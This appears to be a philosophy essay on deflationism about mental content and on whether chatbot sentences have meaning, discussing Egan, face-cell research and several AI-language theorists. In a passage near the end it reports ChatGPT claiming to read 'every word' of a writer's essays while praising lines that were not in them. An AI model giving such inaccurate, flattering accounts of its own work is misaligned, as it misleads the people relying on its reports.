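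Egan calls the numbers we assign to the filter's states mathematical contents, but it isn't obvious that they are contents. In a review of the book, *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) objects that a mapping between a system and a mathematical description gives us little reason to say that the system represents numbers. The mapping also involves some choice. A device whose output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high computes "and" if high stands for 1, but "or" if high stands for 0. In *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, Shagrir suggests that computation and content may be more closely linked than Egan allows.

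She seems to have relaxed her own view on this. In 2013, she wrote that the states have their mathematical contents essentially. In her summary of the 2025 book, she sees little point in asking whether a structure really represents a particular vector, and says the mathematical description is justified if it captures the system's causal organisation.

### What the gloss is for

Vision scientists also say that states of the visual system represent edges. Egan calls this cognitive content, because it belongs to the ability that the theory is meant to explain. In her view, it is part of an intentional gloss, an informal description that accompanies the theory, rather than part of the theory itself.

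She thinks that scientists need such a gloss mainly because they wanted to know how people see what is around them and ended up with a theory about Laplacians. Saying that a state represents an edge shows how the theory bears on the original question. The gloss also helps readers keep track of a long process. Early in a project, it can stand in for something that nobody has worked out yet, as when researchers say that people see "shape from shading" before they know how.

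The gloss also allows us to call some of the system's responses mistakes. In dim light, a shadow may set off the state that edges normally set off. The filter is computing the same function as ever, but it isn't helping the person to see an edge, so we say that it has misrepresented a shadow as an edge. For Egan, this error exists only relative to the ability we set out to explain and the gloss we chose for it. (A filter that broke down and computed the wrong value would be in error by a different, mathematical standard.)

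She uses an invented mechanism called Visua to illustrate how much the choice of content can depend on the audience. Visua's states vary with edges on Earth. A physical duplicate on Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, has states that vary with shadows, and tracking shadows there helps its owner see what is nearby. An editor asks for one textbook that will sell on both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers both edges and shadows. Sales on Earth drop, partly because readers now need an appendix to learn how people see ordinary objects such as tables.

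A realist can accept much of this story. Most theories that derive content from causes or history already allow duplicates in different surroundings to represent different things, so the two planets don't show that content depends on anyone's purposes. The word "edgedow" raises a harder problem. If a shadow on Earth sets off Visua's state, that same state is mistaken if it means *edge* and accurate if it means *edgedow*. The realist has to find a fact that settles which it means, while Egan can say that the second description was less useful to readers on Earth.

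### Why Egan leaves content out of the theory

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) reconstructs the argument behind this division. Content helps to explain a cognitive ability only if it belongs to the theory proper, which requires it to be both essential and naturalistic. Content is essential if scientists use it to decide which states count as the same kind, so that a change in content would be a change in the system itself. It is naturalistic if some privileged natural relation determines it. Egan argues that content is neither, because scientists classify the states by the functions they compute and choose the contents partly for pragmatic reasons.

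The requirement that content be essential seems too strong. The correlation between Marr's zero-crossings and the edges of objects isn't essential to the filter either, since the filter could have operated without it. Yet Egan puts this correlation in the theory proper, because we need it to explain why the filter helps anyone to see. So a fact can help explain a mechanism even if the mechanism could have existed without it. Orlandi makes a related objection with an aneroid barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge. Whether two states are of the same kind may depend on what they are for, so Egan can't simply assume that the filter in an ear would be in the same kind of state as the filter in an eye.

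The argument therefore depends more on the claim that no natural relation determines content. Egan's evidence for this claim is the long disagreement over cases like the frog. She would ascribe the content *fly* to explain the frog's place in its environment and *small, dark, moving thing* to explain how its visual system works. She says that "content doesn't causally explain anything". Once we know the causes and effects of the frog's state, she thinks, the word "represents" only draws attention to some of them.

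Realists such as Shea agree that relations between a state and the world provide the explanation, but they identify content with the relation that explains success. In his replies to reviewers, Shea reports Egan's objections that his account has an unrecognised pragmatic element and that it leaves contents with nothing to explain. The second objection seems partly a dispute about labels, because if a cell's correlation with the rat's location explains how the rat finds food, the explanation is the same whether or not we call the location the cell's content. The first objection matters more, because a realist has to show that the facts pick out the relation without help from the explainer.

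### The face cells

Heemskerk accepts both of Egan's requirements and tries to show that *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* meets them. For this 2017 study, Le Chang and Doris Tsao recorded from single cells in macaques while the monkeys looked at faces.

Chang and Tsao began with 200 photographs of faces from an online database and marked landmarks on them by hand, such as points around the eyes and along the hairline. They used principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that vary most, to reduce the landmark positions to 25 numbers for each face. These numbers describe what they call shape. The first one combines changes in the hairline, face width and eye height. Another 25 numbers describe appearance, which is roughly the skin and colouring. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing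 areas*, which copies the method, describes appearance as what still varies after software has moved every face's landmarks to the same average positions.

A face is then a list of 50 numbers, and software could generate new faces by choosing the numbers at random. For each cell, Chang and Tsao averaged the faces it had seen, giving more weight to those that made it fire more. This average gave them the cell's axis, the direction in which a face has to change for the cell to fire more. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes the resulting rule as

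*r* = **c** · **f** + *c*₀,

where *r* is the cell's response, **f** is the list of numbers for the face, **c** is the cell's axis and *c*₀ is a constant. The dot means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

We can do this by hand if we use one number for shape and one for appearance, instead of 25 of each. Suppose a face has shape 3 and appearance 1. If we leave out the constant, a cell with the axis (2, 0) responds with 6, whatever the face's appearance, and a cell with the axis (0, 2) responds with 2, whatever its shape. Anyone who knows the two axes can work backwards from the responses 6 and 2 to the face (3, 1). *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* describes this step for whole populations of cells as inverting the transformation from faces to responses.

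According to Heemskerk, each real cell encoded 6.1 of the 50 dimensions on average. Cells in the middle face areas (ML and MF) responded mostly to shape, and cells further forward, in AM, responded mostly to appearance, though each region had both kinds. (Heemskerk reverses the areas in a few places, but the sentence he quotes from Chang and Tsao has them in this order.) Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the faces the monkeys had seen with high accuracy from only 200 cells, and they concluded that the brain probably reads the cells in the same efficient way.

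Heemskerk argues that both groups of cells compute the same mathematical function, a dot product, yet Chang and Tsao treat them as two kinds because one group encodes shape and the other appearance. Content therefore distinguishes the kinds, a role that Egan reserves for mathematics.

### How coding limits content

To meet Egan's other requirement, that something determine content without reference to anybody's purposes, Heemskerk appeals to encoding and decoding. He says a state encodes a property if some mathematical function maps values of the property to values of the state. Decoding recovers the property from the state. What a state can encode is limited by what the system can take in, and further by what later parts of the system can recover.

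His example uses "grue", which here means green if seen before 2040 and blue if seen afterwards. Until 2040, a detector for green and a detector for grue respond to the same things. Following Neander, Heemskerk points out that a grue detector would need a clock, so we can exclude *grue* if the system has none. He then supposes that a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue. A scientist with a clock could use this neuron to detect grue. But if the cells that receive its signals treat every rate above 50 as 50, the system can't tell the two rates apart, so grue is not part of what the neuron represents for the system.

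This distinction also matters in neuroscience. Heemskerk cites a 2018 study by Grootswagers and colleagues, who found that only part of the information they could decode from brain activity was related to behaviour. A researcher who ascribes to the brain everything a computer can extract from a recording may be describing the computer's abilities more than the brain's.

He also needs to show that a change in content would change the system. He imagines that all faces become as flat as a mannequin's and begin to emit particular sounds, which the face cells now encode and later areas can decode. If the monkey no longer recognises faces, the change in content has affected what the system does. If it still recognises them, it does so differently, because the cells' axes now have to be defined by sounds.

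Heemskerk draws three principles from this for finding studies in which content belongs to the theory. The study should offer a hypothesis about what the system itself can decode. It should describe content in technical terms defined precisely enough to test. And the representation should serve an ability that connects back to the outside world, as recognising faces does. By these standards, "shape" is part of Chang and Tsao's theory because it means a specific arrangement of landmarks. They give no such definition of "face", so even Heemskerk regards the statement that the cells represent faces as a gloss.

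### Does the case meet Egan's conditions?

It isn't clear that the two groups of cells compute the same function. Doubling and tripling a number are both multiplication, but they are different functions. Similarly, the axes (2, 0) and (0, 2) produce different responses to most faces. The paper on convolutional networks uses a version of Chang and Tsao's method for sorting cells, in which a cell's preference for shape is (*S* − *A*) / (*S* + *A*). Here *S* is the length of the shape part of the cell's axis and *A* is the length of the appearance part. A cell with *S* = 3 and *A* = 1 scores 0.5.

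Heemskerk anticipates this reply. He says that no mathematical principle determines the values on an axis, and that we would learn very little about face recognition without knowing what those values correspond to outside the animal. He is right, because swapping the labels "shape" and "appearance" throughout the study would make the theory false without changing any of its equations.

However, Egan's theory proper contains more than equations. The fact that certain cells respond to the positions of facial landmarks seems to be the kind of correlation she includes in the ecological component. Heemskerk says that the ecological component here would be faces and whatever else goes along with them, and that shape is much narrower. But Egan's definition allows correlations with narrow properties. So the study shows that a theory of face recognition has to mention shape, which Egan can accept.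 It doesn't show that the theory also has to say that the cells represent shape, correctly or incorrectly, because the account of how the cells work doesn't depend on any of them misrepresenting a face.

The thought experiment about sounds doesn't close this gap. Heemskerk defines a change in how the system performs its task as one that would force scientists to reject or refine their hypothesis about it. Moving Visua to Twin Earth would also force them to refine it, because Visua's states would no longer vary with edges there, but its mechanism would be the same. His test therefore detects changes in the theory that Egan wouldn't count as changes in the system.

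Heemskerk does better with the naturalistic requirement. Whether later cells can distinguish 50 from 100 spikes a second doesn't depend on anyone's explanatory aims, and facts like this rule out many candidate contents. They may even rule out some that Egan leaves to the explainer's choice. Heemskerk mentions that a toad may be able to decode only the presence of little black dots, even though catching them is worthwhile because of the flies. But coding limits don't always leave a single candidate. The landmarks on the photograph and their images on the monkey's retina vary together, and later cells can recover one as well as the other. Heemskerk replies that some indeterminacy is harmless if it makes no difference to the explanation, as when several mathematical functions fit the same cell. That is reasonable, though close to Egan's attitude.

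There are empirical doubts too. Heemskerk admits that the brain's reading of the cells is still a hypothesis, because Chang and Tsao's study mainly shows what they could decode. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, a commentary with the same title as the study, dispute that it cracked the code for recognising individual faces. According to *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, face cells' axis for faces at first matches the one they use for other objects, then switches about 100 milliseconds after the picture appears. If so, the content that Heemskerk ascribes to a cell would have to depend on when later areas read it.

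Even a case that fully met both of Egan's conditions would not quite refute her, as Heemskerk recognises, because being essential and naturalistic is necessary for belonging to the theory but not sufficient. He relies on the study containing nothing else that could complete the explanation. But Egan can point to the ecological component, so the content in this case seems not to be essential, though it goes some way towards being naturalistic.

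### Vehicles and the contents used to find them

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question whether Egan can be a realist about vehicles while treating content as a gloss. To find vehicles in a brain, researchers look for signals that vary with something chosen in advance, such as a feature of a picture, and provisionally say that the signal represents it. They then revise both the content and the vehicle. For example, they might start by counting a cell's spikes and later decide that their timing matters, or that they should have been looking at a whole circuit. If we can identify vehicles only with the help of content, it seems arbitrary to include vehicles in the theory but exclude content.

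Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the features researchers look for are "objective determinants of content, not content itself". The relation between a cell and a feature of a picture is part of her theory proper, but she denies that such relations fully determine content independently of the theorist's goals. She adds that a provisional ascription can guide researchers to a vehicle without becoming part of the finished theory. Theorists, she says, want their theories to hold even in environments where a particular gloss would not apply.

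This seems a good answer about the finished theory. We can find a water pipe by assuming that it leads to the kitchen, and the pipe is no less real if it turns out to lead to the bathroom. The answer is less convincing if the choice of content affects which signals researchers group together, and a different choice would have led them to different vehicles. Mace and Roskies suspect that this happens, and that Egan will end up either a pragmatist about both content and vehicles or a realist about both.

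### The purposes of the explainer

Another objection is that content is already there before the explanation begins. In the comments on Egan's summary, a reader called Wolfgang pointed out that she starts from abilities such as seeing where things are, and that even calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" is interpreting the frog. Egan agreed that scientists use content to describe what they want to explain, but denied that the explanation must use it too. She makes the same point elsewhere about biochemistry, which explains life by molecular processes that aren't alive.

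The comparison works if the explanation accounts for everything we meant by "seeing an edge". Egan says the causal theory explains how an organism directs its activity at parts of its surroundings, and that accuracy appears only when we add a gloss. Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, objects that if scientific explanations may refer only to causes, the fact that they don't mention meaning is no evidence that meaning is less real. In *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan denies that we have to choose between the scientific and the everyday picture of people, since her account is supposed to do justice to both.

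Karen Neander raised a more pressing problem after hearing Egan at a conference in 2015. Egan says the right ascription depends on the theorist's aims, but aims have content too. The aim of explaining how people see differs in content from the aim of explaining how geese fly. In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander concluded that Egan either leaves the theorist's aims unexplained or treats content as a basic ingredient of the world. Egan replied in the comments that she was describing how cognitive scientists ascribe content, not offering a metaphysical theory of it.

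That reply is harder to give now, because the 2025 book extends deflationism to ordinary beliefs. According to Orlandi, Egan compares belief to temperature. When we say that something is at 20°C, we use a number to pick out a physical property, without supposing that the thing has a special relation to the number 20. Similarly, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out a set of causes in that person, which helps us predict what they will do. A theorist's aims would presumably also be sets of causes like these.

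This avoids a vicious regress, because the causes exist whether or not anyone describes them. But it doesn't explain why a particular sentence is the right one. As Orlandi notes, "it is raining" picks out the causes of taking an umbrella but not the causes of uncontrollable laughter, and a realist will want to know why. It also isn't obvious what the equivalent of switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit would be for beliefs.

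Egan's critics also doubt that there is a stable position between realism and giving up content. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that deflationism removes the main reason for positing mental representations. Egan's reply to this kind of worry is that we will need content ascriptions as long as we think of ourselves as creatures who solve problems and make mistakes. Neander responds by asking why the ascriptions should remain useful if they describe nothing real. She thinks that if different contents are best for different methods of explanation, then the state really does have each content relative to the corresponding method. Egan could accept nearly all of this, provided that statements about the state's content still mention the methods and the aims behind them.

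### *Snow* for one purpose, *wolf* for another

For the wolf network, the theory proper would include the function from pixels to scores, the weights and units that compute it, and the correlation between snow and wolves in the training photographs. These are enough to explain why the network answers "wolf" for a dog on snow, so we don't have to decide what the unit represents.

On Egan's view, two people can ascribe different contents to the unit without either being wrong. An engineer debugging the network has good reason to say *snow*, because that helps her identify which photographs are likely to cause trouble and gives her a reason to collect more pictures of dogs on snow and wolves elsewhere. Someone explaining to visitors how the network performs its task may prefer *wolf*, because that makes it clear why the unit's activity counts towards the answer "wolf".

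Neander's discussion of toads suggests that the second purpose doesn't require the second content. An ecologist can say that toads hunt prey without supposing that the toad represents anything as prey. Similarly, we can tell the visitors that the unit responds to snow and that this helps the network find wolves. They would understand the task just as well and be better prepared for photographs of sled dogs. If we go by what helps people understand the network, *snow* may be the better gloss.

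Heemskerk's coding limits also favour *snow* over *wolf*. In the training photographs, the unit's activity is a function of whether there is snow but not of whether there is a wolf, since some wolves activate it and others don't. White texture passes the same test, though, so his limits don't favour *snow* over *white texture*. An engineer who expects photographs taken on beaches might do better to speak of white texture.

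Deflationism still allows an ascription to be wrong, and not merely unhelpful. Orlandi argues that some contents are more plausible than others because of how a mechanism works and where it operates. Egan agrees that an ascription needs support from the facts. In her example, we may interpret a system's states as representing the Dow Jones share index only if they follow the index, which, barring a miracle, requires a causal connection to the market. The system must also use the states in a way that contributes to the ability we are explaining. These conditions rule out the theory that every unit represents the temperature of its chip and the claim that the wolf unit represents Tuesdays, whatever the explainer's purposes.

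But *snow* and *wolf* each meet both conditions. The unit's activity is correlated with each, and the network uses it to tell wolves from dogs. Only the explainer's purpose can then count against a gloss, and some purposes are less respectable than others. A company that wants to sell the network might call the unit a wolf detector because this sounds impressive. Egan could reply that she means explanatory purposes, and that a name chosen to impress buyers explains nothing. This reply rules out the company's purpose, but it doesn't help when two people both want an explanation and disagree about which gloss is correct.

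Suppose a regulator asks how often the unit, when active, misrepresented a training photograph. The answer depends on whether the unit means *snow* or *wolf*, so a deflationist would have to say that the question has no answer until the regulator explains what the figure is for.

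## Whether a chatbot's words have meaning of their own

Nobody can look up what the unit in the wolf network means, so it isn't absurd to let the answer depend on what we want to explain. But chatbots write in English, and if one answers a question with "Madrid is the capital of Spain", a dictionary and an atlas seem enough to tell us what the sentence means and that it is true. Several philosophers nevertheless argue that the chatbot's sentence means nothing.

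### Sentence, system and internal state

We can ascribe content to a chatbot's sentence, to the chatbot itself (as what it meant by the sentence), or to some state inside the model. Even when a person is speaking, what the sentence means can differ from what the speaker means. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, imagine a doctor who wants a patient called Mary to have her medication at six. His watch shows four, so he points at her room and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The doctor meant that Mary should have the medication at six, but he said that Jane should have it at seven, and a nurse who gives it to Jane at seven has followed his instructions.

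Whether a chatbot's internal states represent anything is a further question. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, points out that we can think a parrot's brain represents things without thinking that its speech means anything. Conversely, a photocopy of a biography can contain a sentence that means Shakespeare was born in 1564, although the photocopier means nothing by it and has no internal state that represents Shakespeare. So we can accept that a chatbot's sentences have meanings and still deny that the chatbot means anything by them or represents anything.

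The meaning of the sentences is in doubt because of a tradition that goes back to Paul Grice's 1957 article "Meaning", which explains what words mean by what speakers intend. Roughly, someone with a communicative intention tries to change what a hearer thinks, and expects to succeed partly because the hearer recognises the attempt. Stone and Stojnić set out the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

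- A chatbot's sentences are meaningful.
- Sentences are meaningful only if whatever produced them had communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

They support the last claim by pointing out that a chatbot can earn high ratings in training without aiming to convey any particular proposition.

### Looking for meaning outside the system

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, start from externalism, the view that what words and thoughts are about depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In their main example, Lucie applies for a mortgage and a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550. The bank tells her the number represents her creditworthiness, which is very poor. Lucie wants to know what makes the number mean that.

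For some programs, we can find the answer in the code. A program might print "5009 is a prime number" because it has divided 5009 by every whole number from 2 to 5008 and always found a remainder, which is what makes a number prime. Nobody can find a step like this in SmartCredit's ten layers of 128 neurons. When Lucie points to one neuron's output, 13,483, and asks what it means, the bank can only tell her that it is part of a long calculation.

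Cappelen and Dever think the content of a program like SmartCredit should depend on its history and surroundings rather than on the program itself. Engineers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With other training data, the same program might have ended up evaluating people's political affiliation.

But philosophers built their externalist theories on human cases. In Saul Kripke's account, a name refers to someone through a chain of speakers, each of whom intends to use it for the same person as the speaker before. SmartCredit presumably has no intentions. Cappelen and Dever propose to make such theories less human-centred before applying them to AI, so that a causal connection can secure reference without the intention. One of their principles, quoted in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025), is that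 a system can denote the "dominant causal source" of a set of information it received in training.

This principle seems to leave two candidates for what Lucie's score of 550 is about. The old scores depended on borrowers' finances, which suggests creditworthiness, but they came directly from the assessors, which suggests what an assessor would have said. The wolf network raised the same difficulty, since its output could mean *wolf* or *would be labelled "wolf"*. Cappelen and Dever also propose choosing between theories of meaning by preferring the ascriptions that would give an interpreter the most knowledge. This supports the creditworthiness reading if the scores predict who repays. But if the assessors were prejudiced, the bank might learn more by treating 550 as information about assessors, even though no bank uses credit scores that way.

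Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, object that this principle ascribes meaning too freely. They imagine a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like the English word "rain". A listener could learn about the weather from the croak, but it isn't a word.

On Cappelen and Dever's view, we read AI outputs as meaningful because the makers present them that way and because doing so helps us understand very complicated behaviour. A reading is correct if it fits the external facts that determine the content. They offered this in 2021 as a first step and didn't claim to have refuted sceptics. By 2025, according to Stone and Stojnić, they were defending the much bolder thesis that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", which makes assertions and has beliefs and desires. That would resolve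 the three-way conflict by attributing communicative intentions to chatbots. Stone and Stojnić complain that the thesis doesn't explain what such an intention would be in a system whose workings we know.

### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye resolve the conflict by denying that the sentences are meaningful. They argue that a string of words has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions and other attitudes, and that language models don't have those attitudes.

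To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman, Sita, who sees something caught in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect us to judge her statement false. If so, "bat" meant the animal, and it seems that her intention made it mean that. They find the same dependence on intention in pronouns and in words such as "tall". A boy who is 130 cm tall is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being, and the speaker's intention determines which comparison applies.

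Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that all words depend on intentions, not only the ones in these examples, because no sound or mark has a meaning by itself. Conventions give it one, and since there are endless possible conventions, something about the speaker has to determine which of them she is using. A Canadian who says that there is something in the boot is talking about footwear, while a British speaker may be talking about a car. The intention needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, and that a thought containing one of them explains why she spoke.

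For the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on how language models process text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which it selects by frequency rather than meaning, and gives each token a number. "Bat" gets the same number, and so the same vector, whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same sort of network can be trained on brain scans or protein structures, and they argue that nothing inside it marks its data as language. They conclude that if a model has any implicit beliefs, these are about which tokens tend to occur together.

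The claim about vectors is true only when text first enters the model. Stone and Stojnić explain that later layers compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, based on the words around it. Training leads the model to give "racket" one vector when "tennis" and "serve" are nearby and a different one when "din" and "banging" are. Studies of BERT, an early language model, found that it distinguishes word senses in this way. So a model can have something like Sita's two separate concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still reply that having two different vectors doesn't make one of them about animals. But that is a claim about what internal states represent, and Coelho Mollo and Millière would dispute it.

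### Can a model borrow its meanings?

People often use a word competently while knowing almost nothing about what it stands for. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in which a student who has never heard of Peano reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, since the proof was Gödel's. She can refer to Peano because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model gets its words in the same way, because it learns from text in which people have used those words meaningfully.

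Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but deny that it removes the need for intentions. Kripke noted that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. On his view, a speaker borrows a name, rather than just reusing its sound, only if she intends to keep its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a very slight intention would do, perhaps just a general one to belong to a linguistic community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that such an intention might settle which language someone is speaking, but it can't settle which kind of bat she is talking about.

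Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention to borrow can be slight. For the student, it consists in having formed a concept of Peano from the website, which then explains her later use of the name. But a model also forms internal states from texts about Peano, and these affect what it writes about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to say that these states have no content and so aren't concepts. Their reply to the argument from deference is therefore only as strong as the case for their second premise.

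### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić accept the ordinary judgement that chatbots' sentences are meaningful, and deny that meaning requires intentions, even when people speak. Suppose a quiz contestant tries to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" by a slip of the tongue. Although she didn't intend to use the word "rats", it still meant rats, so what she said is false and she loses the point.

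On their account, which word a speaker produces depends on which item her language-processing system selects. What the word means depends on its history, which runs back through earlier speakers to whoever coined it. "Racket" is two words with separate histories, and only the one for sports equipment goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand. Likewise, when an aardvark is named Napoleon, its name is a new word with the same spelling as the emperor's, so we can't sensibly say "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" to mean that the emperor lost and the aardvark needs a bath.

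This account is compatible with what Hattiangadi and Schoubye say about Sita, because people's intentions usually influence which word they select. It also applies to language models, which select words they have learned from human text. Stone and Stojnić compare these models to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves although it doesn't intentionally follow the rules.

The quiz example only partly supports them. The contestant knows English and has a concept of rats, so her slip shows only that a word can have a meaning the speaker didn't intend on that occasion. To conclude that words would mean anything if the speaker had no attitudes at all, we also have to accept that selection and history are sufficient.

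Pronouns are another difficulty, because their reference changes from one use to the next. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language determine it, and give this example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers take this as a mistake about Reagan's gender, even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", however, "him" refers to Phil if Liz was responding to the tickling, and to Stanley if she was doing something similar to what Phil did. Stone and Stojnić hold that the sentence has two possible underlying structures, each of which fixes what "him" refers to. But it isn't clear what would determine which structure the sentence has when a chatbot writes it.

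Stone and Stojnić base much of their case on how we need to describe chatbots' errors. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It assured her that it was reading "every word" and praised lines that were not in the essays. We can call what it said false only if its sentences have their ordinary meanings. Someone who thinks they are meaningless has to say, more awkwardly, that ChatGPT produced strings that readers were likely to interpret as false claims. On Stone and Stojnić's view, we understand a chatbot by the same linguistic rules we use with each other, and a reading is correct if it follows those rules. This view does not imply that ChatGPT meant to deceive Guinzburg, or that it meant anything at all.

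### Libraries and invented names

Lederman and Mahowald examine bibliotechnism, the idea that language models are more like libraries than librarians. A library passes on what people have written but has no beliefs of its own. If this idea is right, a model's sentences can have only derivative meaning, which they get from earlier human writing, as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. The obvious objection is that models constantly write sentences that nobody has written before.

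Lederman and Mahowald answer by considering programs simpler than a chatbot. One picks words at random from a collection of human texts. Each "Shakespeare" it copies refers to the poet, but if it printed "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be an accident, like one the wind has blown into sand. A slightly better program replaces the name in a human sentence with another. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever written it. The word "Plato" gets its reference from earlier uses, and the sentence gets its structure from the original.

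Language models do something similar on a larger scale if their output depends in the right way on whether the training text was intelligible. Text is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of its language. As a rough test, Lederman and Mahowald ask what a model trained on gibberish would produce, and the answer is gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye propose a different test. Suppose that people wrote exactly the same texts in a language whose words had wildly different meanings. The model would learn the same weights and give the same answers, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that it isn't sensitive to intelligibility. This test seems too strict, because a photocopier would also make the same marks whatever the words on the page meant, and they accept that photocopies are meaningful. The bibliotechnist can say that a model trained on the other language would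 inherit that language's meanings.

Newly coined names are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text if nobody had called him that before. They also suggest asking a model to draw a new picture with typed characters and name its parts. No earlier writer could have referred to those parts, because they didn't exist before.

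The name might get its reference from the intentions of other people, such as the raters who helped train the model, the engineers who built it or the user who wrote the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still refer to Robespierre without those intentions. For example, a program that generated random prompts might happen to produce the same request, with no user intending anything by it. They think the case would be easier to explain if the model had intentions of its own, and they note that interpretationism could justify ascribing some to it. A bibliotechnist could instead deny that the new names refer, and still hold that the model's other words have derivative meaning.

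Stone and Stojnić think the new name can refer without any intention. Suppose a friend who is unsure of French history plays the same game and gives the same description, but is trying to describe Paul Barras. Stone and Stojnić say the text is still about Robespierre, because the description fits him. This is plausible when the description fits exactly one person. If it fitted nobody, we would ask the friend who he had in mind, and a chatbot might have no equivalent answer.

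Bibliotechnists hold that chatbots' sentences seem meaningful to us because they are made from meaningful writing, and that we read them correctly when we give them the meanings they inherited from it.

### Meaning from a word's role

Internalists look for a word's meaning inside the speaker, rather than in the word's connections to things or to earlier speakers, as externalists and bibliotechnists do. According to conceptual role theories, a word gets its meaning from the role its associated concept plays in someone's thinking. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models could have meaning in this sense, because they represent a rich set of relations between words even if they have never perceived what the words stand for.

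The easiest example is "and". Someone who accepts both "it is raining" and "it is cold" can infer "it is raining and it is cold", and can infer either part from the combined sentence. If using "and" in this way is all there is to meaning *and*, a model that reliably uses it this way means it too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with high and low voltages in place of true and false sentences. They hold that the pattern gives us the concept *and* only if the things it connects already express propositions, and they have argued that a model's outputs don't.

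This reply relies on the earlier conclusion, which a conceptual role theorist rejects. The theorist can say that words get their meanings together, from a network of relations far richer than any circuit's. But it is hard to see how relations among words could make "bat" about bats, since things other than bats might stand in the same relations. The theory seems more promising for "and" than for names of animals.

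If a word's meaning is its role in the system that uses it, we understand chatbots easily because they use words much as we do. An interpretation is then correct if the word has the same role in the model as it has for the reader. This makes correctness depend on the model's internal organisation, so two chatbots could mean different things by the same sentence.

### Make-believe

People who think chatbot outputs are meaningless still have to explain why we learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say we pretend a competent speaker produced them. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot writes, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." We assume that "bat" refers to the animal because this makes the sentence relevant and likely to teach us something. On their view, there is strictly no fact about what the word refers to, so taking it to mean sports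 equipment would be unhelpful but not a misunderstanding. This is close to Egan's deflationism, with the reader's interests in place of the explainer's.

Mallory develops the idea of pretence using Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience is supposed to imagine a dagger, whatever the farmer who grew the banana intended. A chatbot's text is a prop of the same kind. It has no literal meaning, but within the game of make-believe we are supposed to imagine that a character has said something.

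Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the chatbot ELIZA for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The story is usually told to show that ELIZA deluded people. Mallory doubts that the secretary took it for a person, since she would then presumably have worried about switching it off at night. More probably, she was absorbed in the conversation, as people are at the theatre, and didn't want a colleague to watch her type about her private life.

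We can learn about the real world from games of make-believe. If we imagine Italy as a boot, we can explain where Crotone is by saying it is on the arch. Someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou" has likewise learned something, even if Siri says it only within the game. The rules of the game determine which reading is correct, and they depend on what we are asking. The digits on a calculator usually stand for numbers, but they stand for letters if we turn it upside down to spell words. Whether we should believe the result is a separate question that depends on how the machine works.

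This view also seems odd when applied to the calculator. When it displays 12 after we enter 7 + 5, most people would say that the answer is correct, and wouldn't recognise that they had been pretending. Mallory admits that some people aren't pretending, such as someone who argues with a bot online believing it is a person, and he treats them as deluded. But many users know that they are talking to a machine and still take its sentences literally. If Stone and Stojnić are right, those users are neither deluded nor pretending.

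## What experiments on networks can show about content

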